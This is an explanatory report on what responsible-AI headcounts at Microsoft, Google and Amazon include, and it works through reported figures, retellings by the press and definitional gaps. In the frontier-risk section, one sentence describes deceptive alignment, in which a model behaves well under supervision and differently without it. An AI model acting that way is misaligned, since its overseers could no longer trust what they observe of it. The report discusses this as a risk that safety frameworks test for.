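# Responsible-AI Headcounts at Microsoft, Google and Amazon: What the Numbers Include

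## What responsible-AI headcounts are and how to check one

A responsible-AI headcount is the number of employees a company counts as working to make its AI products fair, safe, secure and accountable. Over 400 people worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, more than half of them full time, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). Some of them work in sales or policy, and the part-timers have other duties, so the figure is larger than the number of researchers testing whether Microsoft's most powerful models are dangerous. To check a headcount, a reader needs to find out what the people counted do and how much of their time they spend on responsible AI.

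Microsoft, Google and Amazon are cloud providers, which rent computing power and AI services to other businesses. All three also develop their own AI models. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, offers models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as well as Microsoft's own MAI models. Google builds the Gemini models, largely at its research lab Google DeepMind, and offers them through Google Cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from several developers, and by 2023 Amazon also had its own model family, Titan.

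Because of this double role, a headcount can include more kinds of work. By May 2024 Microsoft had released 30 responsible-AI tools for its customers. The engineers who build such tools work on responsible AI, but also on products that help sell the cloud. When a provider offers another company's model, that company does part of the safety work. Asked by the UK government about AI safety policies, Microsoft replied that its answers and OpenAI's "should be read together". A count of Microsoft's staff leaves out the people at OpenAI who tested the model first.

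### What the companies mean by responsible AI

Responsible AI is an umbrella term that each company defines a little differently. Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) defines it as the steps the company takes to ensure that its AI systems uphold its AI principles. *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, by Microsoft's president, Smith, and its chief responsible AI officer, Crampton, lists six principles: transparency, accountability, fairness, inclusiveness, reliability and safety, and privacy and security.

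AWS's *Responsible AI* defines the term in eight parts. Most match Microsoft's, but AWS also includes controllability (ways to monitor and steer a system) and "veracity and robustness" (correct outputs even when inputs are unexpected or hostile). By that definition, an engineer who makes a chatbot give fewer wrong answers is doing responsible-AI work, even if the errors were harmless.

Google defines responsible AI more broadly. It concedes in *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone* that a widely accepted definition "has remained elusive", but its own includes both reducing risks and using AI to improve lives and address social and scientific problems. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Google vice presidents Richardson and King (2026) likewise count broad access to AI as part of responsibility, and give flood forecasts for 700 million people as an example of what access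 makes possible. Someone who brings such a forecast to a new country could arguably count as responsible-AI staff at Google, but seems less likely to be included in Microsoft's total.

A typical piece of responsible-AI work is testing for bias in an AI model that an employer uses to rank job applicants. A tester can submit pairs of applications that differ only in a name or some other sign of sex or ethnic group, and compare the scores. If one group consistently scores lower, the developer has to look for the cause in the training data or the model. AWS sells a tool, SageMaker Clarify, that checks for such disparities during data preparation, after training, and once the model is in use. Even a fairly simple model can cause serious harm to an applicant who loses a job because of this bias.

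### Frontier model risk

Frontier model risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, or loss of human control over the system. AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Even a very unfair hiring tool would normally fall outside that definition.

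Another test checks whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Testers might give one group of volunteers access to the model and another only a search engine, set both groups written problems about producing a dangerous pathogen, and ask biologists to grade the answers. They look at the difference between the groups because much of biology is already in textbooks. If the model adds a lot, the developer needs stronger safeguards or has to hold the model back. A statistician could run the hiring-bias test, but this one needs people who know biological weapons, and a company may well look for them outside. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) mentions eight firms and government institutes with expertise in areas such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. These outside experts do frontier work for Microsoft but aren't its employees, so a staff count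 can also understate the effort.

Developers set out their rules for this work in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do when they find them. Under the Seoul commitments, a developer first sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further safeguards. It then tests how close its models come to those thresholds and adds protections where needed. If no protection can keep the risk below the threshold, the developer promises not to develop or deploy the model.

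Each company's framework has its own title and categories. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework covers capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. An update in early 2026 added more on loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the company's Frontier Safety Framework as a complement to its existing responsibility and safety practices. That framework has one set of thresholds for misuse and another for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under supervision and differently without it.

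Frontier AI work is one part of responsible AI, and the boundary between it and the other parts is unclear. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists societal harms as a risk of frontier AI, alongside misuse and loss of control, and societal harms could include much of what a fairness team already studies.

The two kinds of work overlap most in red teaming, where people attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to look for security flaws. By 2024 the team also checked whether models produced stereotypes, while Microsoft was still building up outside testing for biosecurity and cybersecurity. Two years later Microsoft had a single internal platform with tests for both biology research capabilities and the fair representation of people. An engineer who maintains that platform does both kinds of work,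 and you couldn't tell from a job title how much of each. The same is true of security staff who guard a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. They prevent ordinary theft and also keep a dangerous model away from people who would remove its safeguards.

### People, hours and where the staff sit

A headcount counts each person as one, whatever share of their working time goes to the task. A full-time equivalent weights people by working time, so two half-time people count as one. If 100 employees each spend one day of a five-day week on responsible AI, the headcount is 100 but the full-time equivalent is 20.

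Microsoft publishes the first kind of figure. In 2023 it added that, of nearly 350 people, 129 worked on responsible AI full time and the others had it as "a core part of their jobs". That description excludes someone who once attended a training course, but it could include both people who spend one day a week on responsible AI and people who spend four.

How a company organises the work also affects the count. A central team is fairly easy to count because its members share a manager and a budget. Microsoft decided not to rely on one, explaining in 2023 that a single team or discipline "was not going to meet our objectives". It instead followed the model it already used for privacy, security and accessibility. It has a central Office of Responsible AI, a senior leader for the subject in each core business group, and a network of employees in those groups, called responsible AI champions,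 who help colleagues apply the rules. Microsoft calls all these people together the responsible AI community. Its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes them as the people who "operationalize our program at enterprise scale".

A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that a specialist who sits with a product's engineers hears about a risky feature early, while a central team may not see it until shortly before launch. The weakness is that the specialist's manager also wants the product to ship. Microsoft (2023) partly acknowledged this concern when it promised that experts independent of the product team would red-team high-risk systems before deployment.

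Anyone counting these scattered employees has to decide which of them belong. A company can raise its total without hiring anyone by adding responsible-AI duties to existing jobs. The people who joined Microsoft's count in 2023 included both new hires and existing employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). Google would have to decide whether to count its trust and safety teams, which write and enforce rules against abuse of its services. Richardson heads those teams, and King heads responsibility at Google DeepMind. A Google total that included the trust and safety staff would measure something quite different from one that left them out.

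### Why companies publish these figures

Microsoft says it publishes its annual report to share its practices, hold itself accountable and earn the public's trust. But it gave its first total, nearly 350 people, in a May 2023 post that also defended closing its Ethics & Society team. The closure affected seven people and had drawn considerable attention. A loss of seven looks small next to nearly 350, which is a reason to read the total as part of Microsoft's defense, though not a reason to think it is wrong.

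Much of the later reporting followed from two sets of voluntary commitments. In July 2023 the White House secured promises from seven American companies, as the Associated Press reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023). Amazon listed eight promises, including red teaming for biological and cyber risks and research on bias, discrimination and privacy. Because they covered both frontier risk and the older concerns of responsible AI, a company reporting on them had little reason to count the staff for each separately. None of the eight required a staff number. Microsoft made a further promise to publish an annual report on its responsible-AI programme, and the figure of over 400 appeared in the first report.

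The second set came in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carrying them out. Neither set addresses staffing more directly than this. The text does not define "sufficient", and it lets companies withhold commercially sensitive details from the public, so a company can keep the commitment without disclosing how many people it employs on the work.

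Several groups still have a use for the numbers. Microsoft noted in 2026 that business customers in regulated fields want confidence in their AI suppliers, and a large staff is reassuring. Governments ask too, and the UK request to Microsoft covered nine areas of "practice and investment". Legislators deciding whether voluntary promises are enough would want to know what stands behind them. Journalists need a number for the headline. Researchers who compare developers have asked for something more exact. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, a 2025 paper on the Seoul commitments, includes among the facts to disclose which internal groups carry out evaluations and red teaming, what resources they have and how many weeks or months they get. These details would be far more informative than a company-wide total. Staff numbers still measure effort rather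 than results, and a small team may achieve more than a large one if only the small team has the power to stop a release.

### Five checks

1. Find the company's own sentence, and its date. Wording shifts quickly as others repeat it. Bloomberg Law turned Microsoft's "community" into a team responsible for ensuring that its AI products are safe, which suggests a single unit with a single job. Critics slip too. In Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), the advocacy group credited the team with "accelerating scientific discovery"; in Microsoft's report the phrase describes a programme that gives outside academics access to AI models. As for the date, the growth that Microsoft announced in May 2024 had taken place in the second half of 2023.

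2. Look for the time commitment. If the company gives only a headcount, treat it as an upper limit on the full-time equivalent. A phrase such as "more than half" sets a minimum for the full-time staff and leaves the hours of everyone else unknown.

3. Sort the people by job. Researchers, lawyers, salespeople and product engineers can all contribute to responsible AI, but they do different things, and a company may add many of one kind and none of another.

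4. Ask how many work on frontier model risk. It is tempting to assume that few do, and the breadth of the definitions points that way, but it needs evidence: named teams, published tests, job descriptions. A frontier safety framework proves that a company has a policy. It does not show how many people carry it out.

5. Choose a denominator, the larger group against which to express the headcount as a share. More than 100,000 Microsoft employees attended AI conferences and events in 2023, so 400 people are well under one percent of the company's workforce. They are a much larger share of the staff who build AI, and a comparison between companies works only if the denominator is the same for each.

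## Tracing Microsoft's count from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, Microsoft announced that it had "nearly 350 people working on responsible AI", 129 of them full time. A year later, its first transparency report gave the number as "over 400 people", "more than half" of them full time. According to the report, the community grew from 350 members to over 400 in the second half of 2023, "a 16.6 percent increase".

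Microsoft wrote in the 2023 post that its responsible-AI community had grown since it started this work in 2017, in line with its growing focus on AI. It gave no earlier total, so readers can't calculate from the post how much the community grew over those six years.

The two announcements also differ in precision. In 2023 Microsoft gave an exact full-time figure and a rounded total. In 2024 it rounded both, reporting "over 400" people, more than half of them full-time. That means at least 401 people, including at least 201 full-time. These minimums are safe to quote, but more exact figures require arithmetic.

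### From 350 to about 408

Microsoft's 16.6 percent growth figure is consistent with a rise from 350 to "over 400", because 16.6 percent growth from 350 gives 408. A rise to exactly 400 would be 14.3 percent.

If the community started at exactly 350 people, 58 is the only whole-number increase that rounds to 16.6 percent. Microsoft may have rounded the starting figure too, in which case growth from 344 to 401 or from 356 to 415 would also fit. In all of these cases the community gained between 57 and 59 people, so the increase is more certain than the total.

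Full-time staff grew faster. More than half of 408 is at least 205 people, which is 76 more than the 129 of a year before, while the whole community grew by only about 58. The number of people who combined responsible AI with other work must therefore have fallen, from about 221 to 203 at most. (These people are part-timers only as far as responsible AI is concerned. Most of them presumably work full time for Microsoft.)

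The part-time group very probably shrank, although this comparison mixes two dates. The 16.6 percent covers growth up to December 2023, while the full-time share describes the spring of 2024, when the total may have been higher. But for the number of part-timers to have held steady, the total would have had to exceed 430, even if the community had started at only 344. Microsoft could have described more than 430 people as "over 400", but that would be an odd understatement in an announcement of growth.

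A person who moves from part-time to full-time work on responsible AI adds effort without adding to the headcount. The table below estimates the full-time equivalent in both years, using totals of 350 and 408 people, of whom 129 and 205 worked on it full time. The estimate assumes that the average part-timer spent the same share of the week on it in both years.

| Average time part-timers spend on responsible AI | Full-time equivalent, 2023 | Full-time equivalent, 2024 | Growth |
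|---|---|---|---|
| One day a week | 173 | 246 | 42% |
| Half the week | 240 | 307 | 28% |
| Four days a week | 306 | 367 | 20% |

In every row of the table, effort grew faster than headcount. The weak point is the assumption that part-timers' average time on responsible AI stayed constant. If the people who went full time had already been spending most of their week on it, their switch added little effort, and the average for the remaining part-timers would be lower than before. Effort would then have grown less than the table shows.

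The middle row is close to the 300 full-time equivalents that the Center for AI Policy assumed for a rough calculation shortly after the report appeared. With 205 people full time, that figure implies that the others spent a little under half their week on responsible AI. This is plausible, but Microsoft doesn't say in its announcements how the part-timers divide their time, and the range in the table is wide.

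### New hires and new duties

In 2023 Microsoft said it would expand its responsible-AI workforce by hiring, assigning more employees to the work full time, and training more people throughout the company. Bloomberg Law reported that the people added that year included both existing employees and new hires, but Microsoft's account of the growth doesn't give the number of each.

The number of hires can't be worked out from the totals, because the community and the full-time staff can both grow without Microsoft hiring anyone. An engineer who joins from another company to work full time on red teaming adds one each to the community, the full-time staff and Microsoft's workforce. A tester who leaves ordinary product work at Microsoft for the same job adds one each to the community and the full-time staff, but not to the workforce. A product manager who already belongs to the community and drops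 all other duties adds one only to the full-time staff.

Full-time staff rose by at least 76 and the community by about 58. This could mean that at least 18 people moved from part-time to full-time work, as the product manager did, but the totals would be the same if 18 part-timers had left and Microsoft had recruited 76 full-time specialists from outside. The figures are net changes that don't count people who left and were replaced, so they give neither a useful minimum nor a maximum for new hires.

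Microsoft's figures for its responsible AI champions support Bloomberg Law's report that existing employees were among the additions, but they don't show what share those employees made up. The company had over 140 champions by the time of the 2024 report, and more than 50 of them had joined the programme in 2023. Senior leaders choose champions from within their own organisations, so the role is usually a new duty for an existing employee. If most of these 50 were also new to the community, they would account for much of its growth. However, some may have already belonged to it in another role, and some probably joined before July, when the period of 16.6 percent growth began.

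A change in the counting rules could also have raised the total. In 2023 Microsoft described responsible AI as a core part of the part-timers' jobs. The passage that gives the 2024 total has no such description, so the company may not have applied the same test and could have included people with lighter duties. But a looser rule would mainly have added part-timers, and there were fewer of them in 2024 than in 2023, which is some reason to doubt this explanation.

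Microsoft said some of the full-time growth went into shared responsible AI infrastructure, red teaming, and checks on whether products were ready to launch. This makes it less likely that the company only relabelled existing jobs, though employees could have moved into these roles from elsewhere in the company.

### The closure of the Ethics & Society team

Microsoft wrote in its 2023 post that in 2022 it had invested in the team responsible for Azure OpenAI Service and moved some members of Ethics & Society into user research and design teams. According to the company, it then closed the rest of Ethics & Society, which affected seven people.

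Seven is therefore the number of people who remained at the end. Microsoft didn't say in the post how large the team had been before the transfers or how many people it had moved. Using seven as the size of the team that Microsoft broke up leaves out the people it had already transferred.

The transfers are also hard to see in a headcount. Suppose a company has 12 full-time responsible-AI specialists. It moves eight to product teams, where they spend half their time on responsible AI, and lays off the other four. The headcount falls by four and the full-time equivalent by eight, but no full-time posts remain. Former members of Ethics & Society who moved to design teams could also have stayed in Microsoft's count, as long as responsible AI remained a core part of their jobs.

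Microsoft acknowledged that the team's early work had been important, but explained the closure by saying that experience had shown which structures were most effective in getting responsible AI practices adopted across the company. Bloomberg Law described the closure as part of layoffs across the technology industry that also hit trust and safety teams at Meta and Google. The two accounts are compatible, since Microsoft's preference for specialists inside product groups could explain why it cut these jobs rather than others.

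Microsoft later added more than 70 full-time people within about a year, so it isn't withdrawing from responsible AI. But someone who objected to the closure may have valued a separate group of ethics specialists, with its own manager and its own view of a product. Adding staff for infrastructure and launch checks doesn't replace such a group, and the total doesn't show whether one exists.

### How the figure changed in retelling

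News outlets and advocates condensed the May 2024 figures to a sentence or two, and most of them altered something, most often the noun. Nguyen (2024), in *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year*, kept "over 400" and the correct six months, but called the community a "responsible AI team". Bloomberg Law also called it a team and dropped "over", giving an increase from 350 to 400. That is a 14.3 percent increase rather than the 16.6 percent Microsoft reported, so a reader may suspect an error that Microsoft didn't make.

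The word "team" is also misleading when the same article mentions the Ethics & Society closure, as Bloomberg Law's does, because it suggests that Microsoft shut one team and enlarged another that did the same job.

People Matters' *Microsoft goes all-in on responsible AI, team now exceeds 400 people* differs most from the original. It describes a "dedicated responsible AI workforce" of more than 400 employees and "over 400 specialists in ethical AI". "Dedicated" suggests that these people do nothing else, but the same article reports that more than half of them focus exclusively on this work, which leaves a large minority who don't. "Specialists" is also doubtful, because Microsoft wrote that some members provide expertise in the subject while others build up practices and compliance processes. A reader who concludes that Microsoft has 400 full-time specialists could be overestimating the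 full-time staff by a factor of almost two.

The Center for AI Policy made the opposite mistake when it described nearly half the community as having "only part-time or occasional duties". It was right that these people didn't work on responsible AI full time, which most headlines missed. But Microsoft never called their duties occasional, and its 2023 description of those duties as a core part of the job suggests they were more regular. If a critic reads "occasional" as a few hours a month, the full-time equivalent drops to little more than the number of full-time staff.

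AI Business' *Microsoft Highlights Responsible AI Efforts in New Report* was brief and accurate. It kept the word "community", gave the total as more than 400 members and rounded the growth to 17 percent. The rounding makes little difference, since 17 percent growth from 350 still gives about 410.

### The 2025 and 2026 reports

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* doesn't give the community's total size, how many members worked on responsible AI full-time, or an updated number of champions. Microsoft wrote that its governance community had "grown" to include corporate vice presidents, division leads and lead champions, but this refers to new types of role and doesn't show whether there were more people overall.

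The report also introduces a distinction between two groups that anyone extending the series could confuse. The Responsible AI Governance Community, as Microsoft now calls it, consists of the Office of Responsible AI and the network of leaders and champions in the company's divisions. The wider responsible AI community also includes researchers, engineers and the AI Red Team. If Microsoft published a number for the governance community alone, it could be well below 400 even if no one had left.

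Microsoft listed the 2024 total among that report's key takeaways. In the 2026 report, it gives no total in the key takeaways or in its account of how it governs AI. It says that it deepened its investment in the members who build custom AI systems for customers, but doesn't give their number there. The investment could have gone into hiring or into training existing members.

Most of the other numbers in both reports measure activity. In the 2025 report, Microsoft counted 6,798 attendees at seven learning sessions on responsible AI, and 738 projects at its annual hackathon that included a focus on the subject. Attendance figures like these add up visits, so an employee who went to all seven sessions could be counted seven times. In the 2026 report, Microsoft counted more than 3,000 engineers at workshops on the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with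 some independence. Attending a workshop doesn't make these engineers part of the staff who work on responsible AI.

All three transparency reports state that 99 percent of employees completed the company's ethics course, which includes responsible AI. The figure is useful for checking that the training reaches nearly everyone, but it has almost no room to rise and would not change if the responsible AI community doubled or halved.

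The AI Red Team's workload comes closer to measuring capacity. The team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, an increase of about half. A larger team could explain this, but so could better tools or shorter operations. Microsoft describes the team's testing as partly tool-based, and the company was also developing software in those years that automates attacks on AI systems. Without knowing how much work an operation takes, one can't convert the increase into a number of staff.

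According to the 2026 report, more than 80 people from over 30 teams helped to rewrite the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building and using AI. This figure covers only the participants in that project, some of whom came from security and product development, and is not a new total. Comparing it with the 2024 figure of 400 therefore provides no evidence that staffing fell.

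Microsoft's figure of over 400 people working on responsible AI dates from May 2024, and anyone citing it in late 2026 should give that date. Microsoft's experts received more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. The responsible AI community may have grown to keep up with this increase, or a similar number of people may be handling more cases with the help of Microsoft's automated sorting.

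## Finding what Google and Amazon have claimed

Google and Amazon don't give a company-wide total for responsible-AI staff in their main public documents on the subject. Google announced in 2021 that one research organisation would grow to 200 people, and journalists later reported the size of a smaller team that reviewed products. Amazon writes about its responsible-AI teams without giving their size. Both companies publish many other numbers, such as counts of papers, tools and training hours, and some are easy to mistake for headcounts.

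### Google's target of 200 researchers

In May 2021 Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering at Google, said at a Wall Street Journal event that hiring would expand the responsible AI team she led to 200 researchers. Kanebridge News' *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*, a reprint of the Journal's report, adds that Google planned to double the team "in the coming years". Croak also said Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, had promised a larger budget for a team that checks code and products for harm.

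Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI group, left in late 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google fired the other co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, for allegedly sharing internal documents with outsiders.

If 200 was double the existing number, Croak had about 100 people in May 2021. Google had assembled this group largely by merging existing teams, a reorganisation that Grant and Bass (2021) reported that February in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*. According to Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?*, a Google representative later said 10 teams were merged, while Tulsee Doshi, the new organisation's head of product, remembered five or six. Either way, most of the 100 were probably already at Google under other managers.

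The Ethical AI group was a small part of this organisation, about a tenth if the news site Recode was right that it had 10 people. The organisation's full name was Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, and Google could have expanded it to 200 people without adding anyone to the Ethical AI group. But headlines called the whole organisation Google's AI ethics team, so a reader who had followed the departures might think Google was going to rebuild Gebru and Mitchell's group with 200 people.

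At least one journalist got the number wrong. In *"Let's Not Become Evil"... Google Doubles AI Ethics Research Staff*, Cho wrote in the South Korean outlet Asia Economy that the team would grow to 400, "twice the current size". Cho cited the Wall Street Journal event, where Croak had given 200 as the size after doubling. Cho probably took 200 for the current size and doubled it again. Because Cho named the source, readers can find the mistake by checking the newspaper's report. Anyone who didn't check would overestimate both the target and the existing team by a factor of two. They might also conclude that Google wanted as many people in one research organisation as Microsoft counted in its whole responsible AI community three years later.

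### A year after the announcement

Croak had set no deadline for meeting the target. In June 2022, Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* reported that Google had declined to give a timeline or disclose any change in staff and funding over the year.

Alex Hanna, a former senior research scientist on the Ethical AI team, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened" and thought the plan had more to do with marketing. Hanna and Dylan Baker, a software engineer who had also left the team, said Google had made little progress on its other promises, such as clearer rules for reviewing research on sensitive topics. Croak replied that Google was "continuing to grow our teams working on Responsible AI" and increasing its overall investment.

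Hanna and Croak could both have been right. A team that goes from 100 people to 110 has grown but hasn't doubled, and Croak's phrase could include teams outside her own organisation. Hanna's evidence is also limited, since she had worked in a group of about 10 people and had left in February 2022, nine months after the announcement, to join a research institute that Gebru founded. Still, Google could have settled the question by publishing the headcount. Croak's organisation had probably not reached 200 by mid-2022.

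Even an exact figure for 2022 might not have been comparable with the one for 2021. According to Doshi, Google had moved its accessibility team to another part of the company. Product, legal and policy teams with related duties were outside the organisation, as were researchers who studied fairness in particular fields, such as image recognition. Suppose the organisation started with 100 people, hired 30 and lost an accessibility team of 15. Its headcount would rise by only 15, to 115.

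Some critics thought more staff would achieve little. In 2021 Baker, then at Google, told Tech Brew that adding people was "nothing but posturing" while executives could block or fire anyone they saw as a threat. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, expected Google to hire researchers who wouldn't ask questions that affected its profits. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's organisation, was more positive about the company's direction. He said some teams, such as YouTube's, asked for ethics reviews, but that product divisions didn't have to get one.

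Writers should therefore cite the 200 as a plan that Google announced in May 2021 for one research organisation. "Google has 200 AI ethics researchers" presents the plan as already achieved, and "Google has 200 people working on responsible AI" also leaves out everyone who worked on it elsewhere in the company.

### The Responsible Innovation team

Google's Responsible Innovation team checked whether products complied with the AI Principles, the company's published rules for its AI work. Jen Gennai founded the team in 2018. Its members included experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. Google wrote in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* that it had expanded the team that year and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, but it gave no figure for the expansion.

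The number came from press reports in early 2024, when Google split up the team. Wired broke the story, and other outlets repeated the details. BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* put the team at about 30 people, of whom 10 percent (about three) stayed and 90 percent (about 27) moved to trust and safety. Gennai had already left, as had the team's lead specialist on the ethics of the AI Principles, who joined Salesforce. There were no reports of layoffs.

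According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, Google responded that the change brought responsible AI to the centre of its trust and safety efforts. Brian Gabriel, a spokesperson, said it would strengthen and extend this work across the company but wouldn't explain how Google would organise the reviews. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes centralised expert reviews of AI applications before launch, so the company still does this kind of work. The report doesn't give the number of reviewers.

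If the 27 people kept their duties, the move did not change how many people at Google worked on responsible AI, but a count limited to teams with "responsible" in their name would have fallen by 27. Critics could object to the loss of a separate group, as with Microsoft's Ethics & Society team, but the transfers were not job cuts.

BTW Media also mentions hundreds of other Google employees who work on AI oversight. This is the closest the coverage gets to a company-wide figure, and it would put Google near Microsoft's range. But "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, and the article doesn't define oversight. The figure is mainly useful as evidence that the 30 people in Responsible Innovation are not Google's whole effort.

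### Dividing reviews by people

Digital Watch credits the Responsible Innovation team with reviewing over 500 projects in 2023, including Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. The number matches Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), which reports that the company more than doubled its AI Principles reviews, to more than 500. However, Google didn't attribute all of these reviews to this team, and it noted that some product areas had developed their own review processes.

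If 30 people had carried out 500 reviews, each would have completed about 17, or one every three weeks. At that rate the team would have needed no more than about 15 people in 2022, when Google did fewer than half as many reviews. But there is no sign that the team doubled in size during 2023. Google says it handled the extra reviews through a company-wide process, which checked early product designs against legal requirements and the AI Principles. The amount of work per review probably changed.

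Reviews also differ a lot. When Google considered letting its products generate photorealistic images of people, reviewers weighed the danger of deepfakes against the benefit to small businesses that need pictures. They agreed on a release with strict testing and filters. A minor feature in an existing product presumably takes much less discussion, but it also counts as one review.

### What Google counts in its progress reports

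Google's reports of February 2025 and February 2026 name several teams but give neither their sizes nor a total headcount. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) lists results to date, including more than 300 research papers on responsibility and safety and $120 million for AI education and training around the world.

A paper can have one author or thirty, and one researcher can contribute to ten papers in a year. Google also collaborates with outside institutions, whose employees don't belong in its headcount. The company also defines responsible AI broadly. Its selection of recent responsible-AI publications includes a paper on Imagen 3, an image generator, and an essay on the opportunities of AI for science. Presumably, not everyone who built Imagen 3 would describe themselves as responsible-AI staff.

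Counts of red-team exercises come closer to measuring work, but Google's two figures cover different periods. By February 2025 its Content Adversarial Red Team, which looks for ways to make products generate harmful content, had carried out over 150 exercises in total. A year later Google reported over 350 for 2025 alone. The annual rate therefore rose by more than the 133 percent that comes from treating both as annual figures, unless the team was less than a year old when Google published the first one.

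You can't tell how many testers Google employs from the increase in its exercises, just as you can't tell how many Microsoft employs from its AI Red Team's operations. Google wrote in 2025 that its AI tools help human testers and increase the number of attacks they can try, and by 2026 it was using automated red teaming alongside human testers. Comparing the two companies' totals doesn't help either, because an exercise and an operation may involve very different amounts of work.

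Some of Google's figures are counts of people, and these are the most likely to be mistaken for a responsible-AI headcount. The table lists five from the 2023 and 2025 reports.

| Google's figure | Report | Who the people are |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 2025 | Outside experts who advised on the risks and benefits of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts molecular structures |
| More than 1,000 | 2023 | Employees around the world who gave feedback for AI testing |
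| About 1,800 | 2023 | Employees who completed a new training game on AI ethics |
| 19,000 | 2025 | Security professionals who used Google's questionnaire to assess AI risks in their own organisations |
| More than 20,000 | 2023 | Employees who completed an older game about the AI Principles |

The 1,000 employees are the easiest to mistake for a responsible-AI headcount, because they work at Google, their feedback helps make its models safer, and 1,000 is a believable number for a company of that size. But Google describes them as representing the international diversity of its users, and it values them for the 39 countries and regions they come from and the 85 languages they speak. It doesn't report how much time they spend giving feedback. If each gave an hour a week, together they would equal 25 full-time employees.

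Adding up the sizes of individual teams doesn't produce a total for Google either. The 10 people in the Ethical AI group belonged to the organisation that was supposed to grow to 200, so adding both figures would count them twice, and the 200 was a target. The figure of 30 for Responsible Innovation dates from when Google broke up the team, and a responsibility team of roughly 90 people may overlap with some of the others. The sum would also leave out several teams whose size Google hasn't given in these reports, including Google Cloud's responsible AI team, which advises business customers, and the Novel AI Testing team, which evaluates new kinds of systems such as advanced agents.

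### How Amazon describes its staff

Amazon comes closest to a staffing claim when it refers to "a team of dedicated responsible AI experts", which works alongside its engineering and development organisations. The phrase doesn't indicate the team's size.

Amazon gave more detail about its organisation in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to a questionnaire published by the OECD. A central Responsible AI Governance team coordinates policy. Other responsible-AI teams around the company write requirements for the people who build products and check whether those people meet them. This resembles Microsoft's arrangement, so the "team" in Amazon's earlier phrase is probably one of several.

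The 23-page OECD document gives no number for any of these teams. The questionnaire has questions about how a company builds risk management into its governance and whether it trains the relevant staff, but none about how many staff there are. The lack of a number from Amazon is therefore only weak evidence that the number is small or that the company wants to hide it.

The people Amazon does count in the document work at universities. With the US National Science Foundation, it funded a three-year programme on fairness in AI that supported 70 faculty members. Another programme has paid for 65 PhD fellowships since 2021. Amazon deserves some credit for funding these researchers, who may do valuable work on AI safety, but they aren't its responsible-AI staff. Adding the two figures to get 135 Amazon-backed AI safety researchers would be misleading even as a count of outsiders, because Amazon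 doesn't describe the fellowships as limited to safety.

Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* introduces seven of the employees by name. Amazon's Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) organisation, which develops the company's own models, has a responsible-AI team whose scientists work on training data, human feedback, evaluations and, in at least one case, frontier risks. A separate policy and product group writes the rules the models must follow and oversees red teaming. The article presents the seven as only some of the staff, so the figure is a minimum, and too low to be of much use.

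Like Microsoft, AWS has Responsible AI Champions. AWS's champions are employees from various disciplines and roles who take a course together and become ambassadors for responsible practices. AWS presents them as experts who can help customers, whereas Microsoft's champions help their own colleagues. A count of AWS champions would therefore not be directly comparable to Microsoft's 140.

### Amazon's papers, tools and training hours

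Amazon reports its responsible-AI output rather than its staff numbers. Its undated page *Our approach* lists more than 70 responsible-AI "offerings, tools, and mechanisms", more than 500 publications, and tens of thousands of hours of responsible-AI training for employees. None of these figures can be converted into even a rough headcount, and the reason is different for each.

The figure of 500 publications is the least certain, because Amazon describes it in two ways. On its own page, Amazon describes them as published "research papers, studies, and scientific blogs". Amazon Science calls all 500 research papers and says that Amazon "funded or published" them. According to Amazon, the fairness programme with the National Science Foundation alone led to 283 publications by university researchers. If the 500 include these, as the word "funded" would allow, more than half could be the work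 of people who never worked at Amazon. Amazon doesn't say whether they are included. Counting blog posts is a further problem, because a scientist can write one in a day, while a paper may take a year.

Amazon's 70 tools, which include internal ones and ones it offers to customers, can't be converted into a headcount using Microsoft's ratio of people to tools. Microsoft had over 400 people in its community and had released 30 responsible-AI tools for customers by May 2024, or about 13 people per tool. At that rate, Amazon's 70 tools would require more than 900 people. That estimate is unreliable because most of Microsoft's 400 weren't building those tools, and Amazon's list includes "mechanisms", which could be anything from a software filter to a form that a product team fills in before launch. Staffing also varies with the size of the tool, from one engineer maintaining several small tools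 to a whole department working on a large one.

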